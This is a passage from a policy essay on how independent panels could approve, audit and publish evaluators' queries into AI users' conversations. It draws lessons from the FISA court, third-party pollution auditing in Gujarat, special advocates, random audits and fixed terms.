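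An evaluator's code might similarly ask a model to find users who seem to be planning violence. The panel could read all the code and still not know whom the model would select, and a second run might select different people. Using a fixed version of the model and testing it on conversations with known answers would reduce this uncertainty. But the panel would still have to decide whether each search the model writes needs a new approval.

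Access software can block only what its designers treat as a query. If the developer has a separate tool that summarises user conversations, an evaluator could learn about individuals from the summaries without triggering the software. The developer's staff may also have other ways to get at the data. Trask and colleagues ask of any ideal flow of information, "ideal for whom?", and acknowledge that their methods can enforce a harmful arrangement as effectively as a good one.

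### Deferring to the developer

An approver who depends on a developer for pay or access may defer to the developer instead of the state. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of auditing the factories' pollution.

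The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes. Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the audits, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

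Auditors chosen by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants falsely passed, and plants reduced their pollution. Plants were randomly assigned to the two systems, so the difference is good evidence that the new system caused the improvement. But the researchers changed several things together, so the overall result does not show how much of the improvement was due to the source of the auditors' pay.

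*Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for work may compromise auditors hired by technology companies. It favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Either arrangement would suit a query panel. A biased panel might be harder to catch than a biased pollution auditor, because the merits of a query are harder to measure than pollution.

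### A standing opponent

The special advocate Chin proposes for the FISC could see every application and intervene without the judge's permission. The advocate would have to certify that the case belonged to a category Congress had chosen, such as a new reading of the law or a new surveillance technology. This would help when a judge has stopped noticing a difficulty and so sees no need for an outside lawyer.

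According to *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court*, Congress cited Judge Bates's warning about candour when it rejected an earlier version of the idea. Chin replies that most hearings would still be one-sided, so the government could speak as freely in them as before. Jim Baker, a former FBI general counsel, told Chin that including outsiders in the court staff's informal talks with the government would mean copying them into every email. Allowing only formal dealings with the court would avoid this, but Baker thought it would be "disastrous" because it would make the process very rigid and could cause major delays.

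For AI queries, the advocate should represent users and be able to contest any query that returns their messages or singles out a person. Someone also needs the right to contest refusals, because an evaluator who fears losing access may not complain. An advocate could become deferential too. Chin expects a permanent advocate to avoid annoying the court with frivolous filings, but the same caution could discourage justified objections that are unwelcome. Fixed terms and a separate budget would reduce this risk.

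### Random audits

Audits address approvers' reliance on facts supplied by others, which an advocate in a hearing cannot do. Chin wants the special advocate to audit applications at the FISC but does not say how many audits would be enough. Checking one in 1,000 would probably change nobody's behaviour, while checking one in two or three would be a huge burden. The Justice Department's audits of 95 applications between May 2020 and March 2021 took a great deal of its lawyers' time.

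If auditors check 5% of queries at random, an evaluator who runs 40 a year has an 87% chance of at least one audit. If they check one in 1,000, the chance is about 4%. Even at the higher rate, any particular bad query has only a 5% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be large enough to deter people.

Queries should be easier to audit than surveillance applications, because an auditor can rerun the code and compare the results. But auditors who sample only the log would miss anything the software did not record, so they also need to examine the system itself, as government lawyers did when they found the alert list and the filter.

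### Counting requests and testing the approver

A panel should publish how many requests it received, refused and narrowed, and how many the evaluator withdrew after an informal warning. The FISC's draft-stage figures show why this is better than publishing an approval rate alone. These counts can still mislead, because evaluators will adapt to what the panel accepts, and a panel that wants to look strict could demand trivial changes.

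A more direct test would be to send the panel deliberately faulty requests, as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons. If the panel caught 18 of 20 in its first year and only 11 of 20 equally difficult ones three years later, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The test should also include sound requests for unwelcome information, because otherwise a panel could score perfectly by refusing everything.

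### Fixed terms

FISC judges serve a single term, so they don't have to seek reappointment. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can be reappointed after a six-year term, but according to a Just Security article on the board, only one had completed a full term when the article was written. Most had stayed about three years, and the board had often lacked a quorum. A fixed term does little good if members leave early and nobody replaces them.

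Replacing members regularly would keep them from becoming too familiar with a developer and help a panel reconsider old decisions, but it would also remove people who know the developer's systems. The Dutch board, for example, refused one hacking request because it already knew of risks that the application left out. Staggered terms would keep some experienced members on the panel. Members would also need protection from dismissal over an unpopular decision, and a ban on working for the developers for some years after they leave.

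### Publication that nobody under review can block

The long delay over the FISC's March 2026 ruling shows how publication can stall when the losing side controls it. In AI oversight, the developer has the strongest reason to block a report, even though it did not make the request. The developer could have 30 days to propose redactions, after which the panel would rule on them and publish the report. A court could review a disputed passage without delaying the rest.

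Publication would weaken secret precedent and let outsiders see whether the panel treats developers alike. Judge Boasberg told the privacy conference in March that the FISC is "a whole lot less secret than it was", according to MLex. The court has continued to work. But overseers have to use their right to publish. Just Security's article reports that critics, including one of the oversight board's own members, faulted the board for not seeking declassification of its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search system.

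### Delay, leaks and lost oversight

Evaluators often need one answer before they can frame the next question. In a six-week review of 30 working days, they could ask only ten such questions in sequence if each approval took three days, compared with 30 if each took one. Chin notes that the FISC could rule on emergency applications at once and hear the advocate afterwards. A query panel could do the same if a model seemed to be causing immediate harm.

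Every advocate, auditor or inspector who can read conversations or company secrets is another person who could leak them. Software that gives auditors answers without copies of the data would reduce this risk. Publishing a query can also help an attacker, for instance if the results show which dangerous requests a filter misses. In that case, the panel could delay publication until the developer has fixed the filter.

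Approval can weaken oversight by making officials' decisions look beyond question. Law & Liberty's *Time to End FISA's "Star Chamber" Court* argues that the court's approval lets intelligence agencies answer that their surveillance was lawful instead of defending its value. A developer could similarly point to a respected panel even if the panel had rejected the most important queries. A Lawfare podcast on the lessons of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, discusses when private oversight might merely give corporate power new legitimacy.

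Strict review can also lead people to avoid it. Some FBI agents reportedly read through messages by hand to avoid the query rules, and evaluators facing a slow panel might do the same or stop asking. If a query returns only a total that reveals nothing about any individual, it would probably be better to run it at once and audit it later. Queries that return private messages need approval first, because a later audit can't undo the evaluator's having read them.
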